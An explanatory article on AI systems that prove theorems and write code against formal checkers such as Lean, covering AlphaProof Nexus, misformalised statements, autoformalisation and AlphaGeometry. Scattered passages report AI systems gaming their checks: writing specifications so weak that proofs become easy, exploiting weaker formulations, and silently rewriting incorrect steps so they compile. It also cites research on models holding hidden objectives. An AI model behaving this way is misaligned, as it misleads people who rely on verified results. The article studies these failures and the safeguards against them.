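# Formal verifiers as explicit objectives in AI for mathematics and code

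## What it means to put the goal in an outside checker

In some AI systems for mathematics and programming, a learned model, usually a large language model, writes candidate proofs or programs, and a separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects each one by fixed rules. The checker may be a formal verifier that checks each step of a proof, a test suite that runs a program on prepared inputs, or a scoring program that measures how good a construction is. Such a system has an explicit objective because its goal is written in a file that people can read, run and edit without changing the model.

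*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. The user supplies a file containing a theorem in Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, with a gap where the proof should be. Markers show which parts of the file the AI may edit, and the theorem's statement is not among them. A language model fills the gap, Lean's compiler tests the result, and the model uses any error message to try again. At the end, a validator confirms that the proof compiles and that the model has not tampered with the problem. The team ran the system on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine. For one of these, problem 125, the system first proved a version that used the word "density" in an unintended sense. After a line of the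 statement was edited to specify "lower density", the system solved that version too.

A chatbot that answers mathematical questions in prose has no such file. Its developers choose a training objective, but training produces only numerical weights, and as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out, a trained network may pursue an objective of its own, which need not match the one its developers specified. Outsiders have to infer that objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues say a model has an objective when its behaviour is consistent with pursuing it across many settings, including some absent from training. Behaviour can be misleading, though. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent crossing a simulated grid picked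 up a key in 17% of runs although there was no door to open. Weights can be even harder to interpret. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and could not tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. Those were simple linear classifiers, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

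The model in a checker-based system is also a trained network, and what it tends to pursue is just as uncertain. The checker determines which outputs count as finished answers.

### Formal proof and the kernel

Mathematicians write journal proofs in prose and leave out steps that a trained reader can supply, and a referee judges whether the reader can. A formal proof includes every step. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes far too many steps to do by hand, so people use a proof assistant, software in which they write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Even with such software, the work used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack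 spheres, took about 20 work-years.

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users share a library, Mathlib, that by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Anyone who needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again.

A Lean user first writes the formal statement, which is the theorem in Lean's language, and then builds the proof out of tactics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes tactics as small programs that act on the proof state, meaning the hypotheses available and the goals still open. As the tactics run, they assemble a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. Lean then passes this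 term to its kernel, a small core that only checks proof terms.

This division of labour makes the design safe to combine with an unreliable model. A tactic can be buggy, and a language model can guess wrong about which tactics to combine, but Lean's manual notes that such faults do not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks every resulting term. The documentation of Rocq, another proof assistant, calls this the de Bruijn criterion, the principle that the code everyone must trust should be small and separate from the code that constructs proofs. A small kernel also lets other people write a second one. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents an independent checker that can verify all of Mathlib and runs only 20% to 50% slower than Lean's original.

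### A small example in Lean

One very simple theorem is that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true.

```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line holds the formal statement. It introduces two propositions, `p` and `q`, and a hypothesis `h` that both hold (∧ means "and"). The claim to prove, `q ∧ p`, follows the colon. Everything after `by` is the proof. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two, `q` and `p`. The next line proves `q` with the right half of `h`, and the last line proves `p` with the left half. No goals remain, the kernel accepts the term, and later proofs can use the theorem.

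Suppose the author, or a language model, writes `exact h.left` on the third line instead. The open goal there is `q`, but `h.left` proves `p`. Lean marks the line as an error, even though the theorem is true and the mistake is trivial. The error message shows both the proposition `h.left` proves and the one the goal requires.

Suppose instead that the author cannot see how to finish and writes `sorry` on the last line. This is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and it closes any goal, even a false one. The file compiles, with a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. People and AI systems can use the placeholder to outline a long proof and fill in the parts later. However, The Lean Language Reference explains in *Validating a Lean Proof* that a second theorem that relies on `and_flip` gets the editor's usual marks of approval even while `and_flip` has a gap. The command `#print axioms`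 lists every assumption that a theorem rests on, directly or indirectly, and the list includes `sorryAx` if the theorem or anything it depends on has a missing proof.

Users can also add their own assumptions. *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), a post on the programming blog Overreacted, adds the axiom that 2 = 3 and then gives a proof that 2 + 2 = 6, which Lean accepts. So the kernel's acceptance means that the conclusion follows from the listed axioms and definitions. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one its author had in mind.

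### Specifications and test suites

In software, the counterpart of the formal statement is a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. For example, binary search looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. A sample proof on Lean's website shows that, for every sorted list, if the search finds nothing, the value is absent from the range searched.

Most programmers instead rely on a test suite, a collection of inputs paired with the results a correct program should give. Tests are easy to write and quick to run, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of. An interview with de Moura on The Peterman Post opens with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

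Even with a proof, someone still has to write the specification carefully. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), one recurring failure of AI systems that write verified code is to produce a specification so weak that the proof becomes easy.

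### Where the checker acts: training, search and certification

A "verifier-based" system may use its verifier for any combination of three purposes, and the label doesn't specify which.

Developers can have a model attempt many problems and then train on the attempts that the checker accepts, or they can use acceptance directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. DeepMind's AlphaProof, described by Hubert and colleagues, learned by trying to prove or disprove some 80 million formal statements that another model had translated from ordinary mathematical text. A mistranslated statement did little harm in training because it was still a valid problem to practise on, but the same mistake in a finished result would mean proving the wrong theorem.

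In search, the checker guides the model while it works on a particular problem. An error message often provides more information than a bare rejection. In an example from *VERITAS* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 5.5 cited a nonexistent lemma while trying to prove Fermat's little theorem. Lean rejected the name, a retrieval component found an existing lemma, and the proof attempt then succeeded. On hard problems, however, nearly every attempt fails, and a yes-or-no result doesn't show which failures are promising. For one version of AlphaProof Nexus, Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore added a learned grader, a cheaper language model that ranked unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty. A wrong ranking could not put a false theorem into the results, because Lean still had to accept the finished proof.

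The standard has to be highest at certification, the final stage, when the checker examines the finished output and someone relies on the verdict. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones, and recommends the tool Comparator for both. A trusted person writes a challenge file containing statements without proofs, the AI submits a solution file, and Comparator checks that the statements match and that the proofs use only permitted axioms. The slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* give a small example in which the challenge requires a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solution supplies 38 and a one-word proof.

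A system can do without any one of these three jobs. A model that has never had feedback from Lean may write a proof in ordinary prose, which another system then translates into Lean, so that the checker only certifies. Hales describes a very large translation of this kind, Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, which produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. A model trained against a checker can also answer questions later with no checker present, and its users then benefit from whatever skill it acquired but have no guarantee that its answers are correct. So when a system does well, it takes some work to establish which of the three jobs was responsible.

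### Cheap, exact and competitive

Do designs that put the goal in an outside checker keep up with other AI systems only where checking is exact and takes few resources? We need to define "keep up", "exact" and "few resources" before evidence can help answer this.

"Cheap" refers to the cost of one check, in computing time, money or expert hours. It matters because search multiplies it. If a model's attempts succeed independently with probability *p*, and each costs *g* to generate and *c* to check, the expected cost of the first success is (*g* + *c*)/*p*. Take a problem on which one attempt in a thousand works and an attempt costs 10 cents. If a check costs a tenth of a cent, a solution costs about 101 dollars. If a check means 50 dollars of an expert's time, it costs about 50,100. (The figures are only illustrative.)

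An expensive verifier can still be practical if a cheaper check filters the candidates first. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies this arrangement, using a reward model to give every candidate a quick, possibly noisy score and a costly verifier that returns 1 or 0. The key quantity is the probability that a candidate with a given score will pass the verifier. In the example above, if filtering by score keeps one candidate in fifty and never discards a correct one, the expert reads 20 attempts per solution, and the bill falls to about 1,100 dollars plus the cost of scoring.

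A checker is "exact" if it never accepts an output that fails the written goal, which is the formal statement for a proof and the specification for a program. Lean is exact by this standard, except for soundness bugs that let it accept false statements. Test suites and learned graders are usually inexact. An exact checker may still reject correct outputs, though this makes finding an accepted one take more work. A badly chosen formal statement does not make a checker inexact, because the fault is in the goal.

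Small error rates matter more as the search gets longer. Suppose again that one attempt in a thousand is correct, and that the checker accepts every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a thousand attempts, it will accept about eleven, and ten of those will be wrong. A model trained on the checker's verdicts would then learn mainly from errors, even though the checker seems 99% reliable on a single answer.

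"Competitive" covers solve rate, computing time and range of tasks, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, reached a silver medallist's score. That is a strong solve rate, but the computation took days, far longer than human contestants get. AlphaProof's benchmark of past Olympiad problems also left out geometry, because Mathlib did not support it well enough, so a solve rate on that benchmark does not cover the whole competition. Some tasks are outside any proof checker's range. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich observes, in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 but cannot judge whether a theorem is interesting.

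The word "only" in the question implies that checker-based systems need fast, exact checking to compete. Evidence for this would be systems that match or beat their rivals in formal mathematics but fall behind as checks become slower or less reliable. A system that kept up with the best alternatives while relying on slow experiments, partial tests or fallible graders would count against it. Poor results in formal mathematics would instead raise doubts about whether fast, exact checking is enough.

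The comparisons are easy to get wrong. If AI in general advances fastest where answers are easy to check, as some researchers argue, then natural-language systems will also do well in those areas, and strong results from checker-based systems there are little evidence that the checker helped. Two systems may also differ in their underlying models or in how much computing they use. The most informative experiment would give the same model the same budget with and without the checker, and vary one of the checker's jobs at a time. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a partial version of this experiment. They retried their nine solved Erdős problems with a basic agent, a general language model in a loop with Lean, and it solved all nine, though at higher cost on the harder ones. The result suggests that much of the specialised machinery around the model was unnecessary for those problems. But the problems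 were a favourable sample because the full system had already solved them, and every agent had Lean, so the comparison did not test the effect of removing the checker.

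## Stating the goal: from an informal claim to a formal statement

A person or a model has to write the formal statement before a checker can accept a proof of it. Lean cannot check whether that statement matches what its author meant. A statement that doesn't match is called a misformalisation, and Lean's kernel will still accept a correct proof of it.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem asserts that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. His attempt to write it in Lean amounts to this:

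```lean
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The first symbol means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". The code compiles and looks right, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive fixes it.

This mistake could waste a lot of computing time, but it could not produce a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because a false statement has no proof. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. A lecture from a mini-course at VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, includes a Lean theorem that is supposed to state that every prime above 2 is odd, but it assumes that *p* is prime and equals 4. No such number exists, so the theorem is vacuously true, and Lean accepts a very short proof.

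A small error in formalizing a theorem can make the statement false or trivially true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three Lean versions, all of which compile, of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The faithful version states that the set, if it is not empty, contains a point *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in the set. Dropping the nonempty condition makes the statement false, since an empty set has no points. Swapping the quantifiers weakens it to the claim that for every *y* there is some *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), which is true of any function because *x* can be *y* itself.

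### Where the errors come from

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public repository led by Google DeepMind, with 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems. Its contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations. In 252 of these, the informal text was accurate but the Lean translation was wrong. In another 23, the text left out a convention that specialists take for granted, and in 16, the text itself contained the error.

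Just over a third of the 291 involved some subtlety in how Lean represents numbers, types or operations. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. Such an error can also be in a definition, where anyone who reads only the theorem will miss it. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the *i*-th coefficient to be odd for every natural number *i*. In Lean, every power above the polynomial's degree has coefficient 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

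*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks for faults of this kind on five collections of Lean problems used to compare AI provers. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a mechanically confirmed fault. These figures aren't error rates, because the audit counted overlapping versions of the same collections, and half of the confirmed faults were axioms in a single collection. The researchers also corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. One prover then solved three of them and another solved two, though neither had solved any before. Statements that are too weak have the opposite effect, inflating a prover's score.

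### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

A Lean expert can check the Fermat example at a glance. Statements from research mathematics are harder to check because they can depend on definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Buzzard cites a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in algebraic geometry. The Lean statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and an error in any relevant definition could change its meaning.

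Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced that its AI system had proved it in Lean. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines hold the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considered the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

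That evidence counts against some errors but not others. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had replaced the Monster, the largest sporadic group, with some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition were loose enough to let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true and might be easier to prove. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to translate the literature on this classification into Lean, therefore adds a review of meaning after Lean's checks. Its translating model works from a list of common errors, such as moving part of a theorem's conclusion into its assumptions.

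Sometimes the Lean code does not state the paper's main result at all, so readers cannot assume that Lean has checked it. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of them, or 13%, does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

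### Safeguards and what they catch

The basic safeguard is to have someone who knows both Lean and the subject read the statement and its definitions. *Formal Conjectures* requires such a review for every contribution, but a later audit of 100 of its statements still found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could have led to a prover being credited with the intended result without proving it.

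Even an expert may not know what the person who posed a problem meant. The AlphaProof Nexus agent solved problem 57 from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems in a version where certain functions take real values. Green then told the team that he had meant complex values, according to Tsoukalas and colleagues. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent later proved that the counterexample was correct.

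Test lemmas check a definition against known cases. If a definition is supposed to produce the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, the author can require a proof that these are its first five terms. Tsoukalas and colleagues used test lemmas on 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which Google's Gemini model had translated into Lean. Before attempting each conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the first few terms of the sequence. This catches a definition that starts the sequence in the wrong place or uses the wrong rule. It can't catch a mistake in the conjecture itself, such as a missing condition, so people also reviewed the results. They confirmed that 44 proofs were correctly formalised and new.

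Trying to prove or refute a formal statement can expose errors anywhere in it. If a system quickly disproves a conjecture that experts believe, or solves a famous problem in a few lines, the formal statement is worth rechecking. *Formal Conjectures* regularly uses AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove its statements, and people who inspect the results mostly find misformalisations.

Erdős problems 125 and 741(i) show how a proof can expose an ambiguity in the original wording. Both concern the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Density is measured by the share among the numbers up to *N* as *N* grows. If that share settles at a limit, the limit is the natural density. If it keeps swinging between, say, a quarter and a half, the set has no natural density, but its lower density is a quarter and its upper density is a half. The informal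 wording was only "density", and the Lean versions used natural density. After the agent proved those versions, the wording changed to lower density in problem 125 and upper density in 741(i). The agent solved the corrected 741(i) too.

This method depends on the strength of the prover, because it misses any faulty statement that the prover can neither prove nor refute. The results can also be hard to interpret. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the AI prover Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 by exploiting a formulation weaker than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* gives a more favourable account, in which the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis that Aristotle's proof did not use.

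If a problem has a single correct answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, such as 5 and 7, something is wrong with the formal statement. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this test to flag 225 statements. Two judges who weren't told about the conflicting proofs rated 187 of these statements unfaithful and 17 faithful. Once told that two different answers had passed, both judges changed their verdict on all 17.

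AI models can also review statements, and they are much cheaper than experts. *AIProver* (2026) has a model match each clause of the informal theorem to part of the Lean statement, then look for anything in the Lean statement that is not in the original. Such reviews produce many false alarms. On a test set of 92 problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Newer models may do better. For now, these reviews are more useful for choosing which statements an expert should read than for replacing the expert.

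Developers can also try to prevent errors by instructing the translating model. The instructions in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbid weakening a theorem to get a proof through. They say that a faithful statement whose proof is missing, marked with the placeholder `sorry`, is better than a dishonest theorem.

### When the Lean proof differs from the prose proof

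Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that even when a formal statement is faithful and Lean accepts a proof of it, this doesn't show that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct. They distinguish two kinds of autoformalisation (using AI to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language). In the first, the theorem already has a faithful Lean statement, and the AI uses a prose proof as a guide to finding any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI must translate a whole text, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments, without changing their meaning.

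They illustrate the difference with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0 when it should equal 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean correctly accepted that proof, but the prose proof was still wrong.

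*LeanSide* (2026), an independent study, measured how often this happens in its system for translating students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented about 2% of the correct steps (18 of 1,038) and 19% of the incorrect ones (22 of 117). One main cause was that a mistaken step would not compile, so the system kept revising its translation until it had corrected the student's error. Tests on polished proofs would largely miss this problem, and most existing evaluations use such proofs, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026).

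Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every text faithfully. Their example is an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, the book defines *m* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. It then defines *r* = 1/(*m* + 1) and includes the statement that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

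The algebra is trivial, but *r* exists only if *m* does. If *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, then setting *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 always gives a solution, so *m* does not exist and a faithful translator ought to refuse the passage. A Lean version can still compile, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. This makes *m* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

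When the polynomials have at least nine variables besides *n*, no algorithm can decide in every case whether *m* exists, even if it could call on a perfect solver for the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). *m* exists exactly when there is some *n* for which every choice of the other variables fails to solve the equation. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" can make the decision harder, without limit. The researchers conclude that, put informally, faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

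However, this result concerns the worst case. It rules out a translator that always gives the right verdict, but not one that sometimes reports that it can't decide. A translator could leave the existence of *m* as an explicit `sorry` to show readers exactly what the textbook left unproved. Human translators can't decide every such case by a fixed procedure either. The theorem therefore gives little evidence about how often AI mistranslates ordinary mathematics, and measurements such as LeanSide's are better evidence.

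The paper's main practical example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the prose version concerns the solution *N*⁻¹*F* of an equation with a given function *F* on one side. It bounds the solution's derivatives up to order *m* in terms of the derivatives of *F*. The closest result in Lean needs one more derivative of *F*:

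- Prose: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖*F*‖ₘ is the largest absolute value reached by *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m*, and *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires controlling an extra derivative. A second example bounds a term involving pressure. Its Lean version contains an additional quantity, and the argument is substantially different.

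These mismatches cast no doubt on the main theorem. Lean accepted a complete proof that uses the formal versions of the lemmas, so the theorem does not need the stronger bound in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the prose proof is wrong. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the repository's existing statement and changed only imports, labels and notation, which gives some protection against a formal statement written to suit the proof.

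The warning matters to anyone who cites the lemma in its stronger form or studies the paper to learn the method, because they are relying on prose that Lean has not checked. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) addresses this second kind of translation for proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. Its system, Pistis, divides each proof into segments and formalises them so as to preserve the original reasoning. A faithful translation can then show where any gap in the argument lies.

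## Training against the checker: AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Faithful translation matters less in training, because a model can learn from correct proofs of statements that nobody cares about, and a checker can supply millions of them. Google DeepMind has built two systems that get these proofs in different ways. In AlphaGeometry, a program that reasons by fixed rules generates both the theorems and the proofs, and a language model learns from them. In AlphaProof, the model attempts theorems translated from existing problems and learns from the attempts that Lean accepts.

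### AlphaGeometry's generated theorems

AlphaGeometry works on plane geometry problems like those at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a checker with a much narrower language than Lean's, because stating olympiad geometry in Lean would have taken a lot of groundwork. The narrower language can express facts such as "these three points lie on a line" or "these two segments are equal", which was enough for about three quarters of the IMO geometry problems they considered.

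The checker for this language is a symbolic engine, a conventional program with no learned parts. It derives every fact it can from a problem's premises and stops when it finds nothing new, usually within seconds or minutes. It alternates between geometric if-then rules and algebra. In the algebra step, it turns equal ratios of lengths into linear equations by taking logarithms. Suppose *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the logarithms of four lengths, and the engine has established that *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*. These equations rearrange to *a* + *c* = 2*b* and *a* + *c* = 2*d*, so *b* = *d* and the second and fourth lengths are equal.

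The engine can derive facts only about points that are already in the diagram. Many proofs need a point that isn't in the problem statement, known as an auxiliary construction. The language model chooses which point to add from infinitely many possibilities.

A simple example is proving that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine first runs on the premises and gets stuck. The language model then proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine completes the proof from there. Since BD = DC, AB = AC, and AD is shared, triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides and are congruent. Their angles at B and C are therefore equal, and because D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

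The model needed many examples to learn which points are worth adding, but no large collection of formal geometry proofs existed. The team made one by running the engine on nearly a billion random sets of premises. For every fact the engine derived, a traceback procedure found the premises and steps used in the proof. Some proofs relied on points that were not needed to state the conclusion. In one example, the engine used two points, D and E, to prove that a line HA is perpendicular to BC, although neither point is needed to draw HA or BC. The team removed D and E from the problem and put them into the proof as construction steps. This produced a problem and its solution, which requires two auxiliary points.

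This took 100,000 processors 72 hours and produced about 500 million examples, or 100 million after the team removed duplicates. About 9 million of these contained at least one auxiliary construction. The team trained a small language model, with 151 million parameters, first on all 100 million proofs and then on the 9 million with constructions. The training data included no human proofs or human-designed problems.

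For each new problem, AlphaGeometry alternates between the model and the engine for up to 16 rounds, keeping the 512 most promising sequences of constructions at each round. It solved 25 problems on a benchmark of 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022, while an average gold medallist would have solved 25.9.

Trinh and colleagues also tested the system with parts of the training removed. A model trained only on the 9 million proofs with constructions solved 21 problems, and one trained on all the proofs but without the extra round on constructions solved 23. Although the engine does all the deduction, the pure deduction proofs may have helped because the model has to learn what the engine can derive before it can propose useful points. The system still solved 21 problems with either a fifth of the training data or a search that kept 8 sequences instead of 512.

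### How much the engine achieves without a neural model

The original results suggest that the neural network made a large difference. The engine solved 14 of the 30 problems alone and 25 with the trained model. It solved 15 with suggestions from GPT-4, which had no training on the engine's proofs, and 18 with hand-written rules for adding points to the diagram.

Later work found much stronger systems without any neural model. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) returned to a technique from the 1970s that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and uses algebra to decide whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, nearly all within five seconds each on a laptop. They solved 21 by running it alongside AlphaGeometry's engine,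 and 27 by running it alongside the full AlphaGeometry. However, the method doesn't produce a proof people can read.

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) wrote a faster engine and added auxiliary points at random. This solved 25 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry. They then replaced most of the random choices by calculating the diagram's coordinates and preferring points that happen to satisfy an extra relation, such as a midpoint that also lies on an existing circle. The resulting system, HAGeo, solved 28.

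| System | Neural model | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | No | 18 |
| Engine with Wu's method | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine with random points | No | 25 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | 30 |

The network may still have learned something, despite these comparisons. Duan and colleagues' engine averaged 1.75 seconds per problem, compared with 43 for AlphaGeometry's, so it could test many more points in the same time. Without added points, the two engines solved about the same number of problems, 15 and 14. On a larger set of 409 problems, with the same 64-core machine and a graphics processor for the neural model, adding random points solved 204, AlphaGeometry 177 and HAGeo 263. But AlphaGeometry had to run with a much narrower search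 than in the original experiments.

The results show that a learned model should be compared with blind guessing given the same amount of compute. When a check takes two seconds, a system can make thousands of bad guesses, so a good guess is worth less. Fast checking helps every method that can use the checker, including methods that involve no learning.

Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof for problem 1 of the 2020 IMO. The ninth step assumes that three points lie on one line, which the proof has not established. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25. They had an IMO gold medallist read their own system's proofs. The same engine finds and accepts AlphaGeometry's proofs, so a bug in its code can let an invalid proof into the results. Lean checks proofs with a separate kernel to reduce this risk.

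### AlphaGeometry 2

The next version changed almost every part of the system. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) first extended the language to cover moving points, sums of angles and lengths, and problems whose answer is a value. The system could then express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. It still could not express inequalities, three-dimensional problems or problems with a variable number of points.

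They also rewrote the engine, which cut the average time it took to derive everything it could on 25 hard problems from nearly 20 minutes to about 3.4 seconds. The new engine can also handle two names for the same point, which can make some proofs easier. Suppose lines *a* and *b* meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to introduce X′, a point where line *a* meets the circle, and prove that X′ lies on *b*. Then X and X′ both lie on both lines, so they are the same point, and X is on the circle.

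The new language model is larger, is based on Google's Gemini, and was trained on about 300 million generated theorems. Half of the theorems' proofs used auxiliary points, up from 9%. Before proposing a point, the model now also receives the facts the engine has already derived, the further facts that would follow if the goal were true, and the facts that appear to hold when measured in the diagram. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

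AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in its benchmark, which covers every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024 (the team split some problems in two). The first version solved 27, and an average gold medallist would have solved 40.9. The new engine alone solved 16, and the other 26 still needed points added to the diagram. Trying many different constructions was essential here too. When the model made only its most likely suggestion, the system solved 2 of those 26 problems. With 32 varied suggestions and no further search, it solved 9.

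Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO shows how much a good suggestion can help. In a triangle ABC, I is the centre of the inscribed circle, and the line AI meets the circumscribed circle again at P. K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches the inscribed circle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches the inscribed circle. The task is to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°. Midpoints and incentres are rarely easy to relate to each other, and contestants would usually turn to trigonometry or complex numbers.

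AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on the line BI with angle AEB equal to 90°. The right angle puts E on the circle with diameter AB, whose centre is L, so L is equally far from A and E. BI and YI also meet at a right angle, because they bisect two angles that add up to 180°. Triangles ABE and YBI are therefore similar, and so are ALE and IPC. The engine completed the proof by comparing side ratios in these and other similar triangles.

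### AlphaProof: where the problems come from

AlphaGeometry's method needs a way to generate random premises, an engine that can quickly derive their consequences, and a way to trace each consequence back to its premises. Trinh and colleagues expected all of these to be hard to build in other areas. Lean covers far more mathematics than the geometry engine, but it does not derive a theorem's consequences by itself, so a person or program has to propose tactics. AlphaProof therefore had to get its problems from elsewhere and learn to prove them by trial and error.

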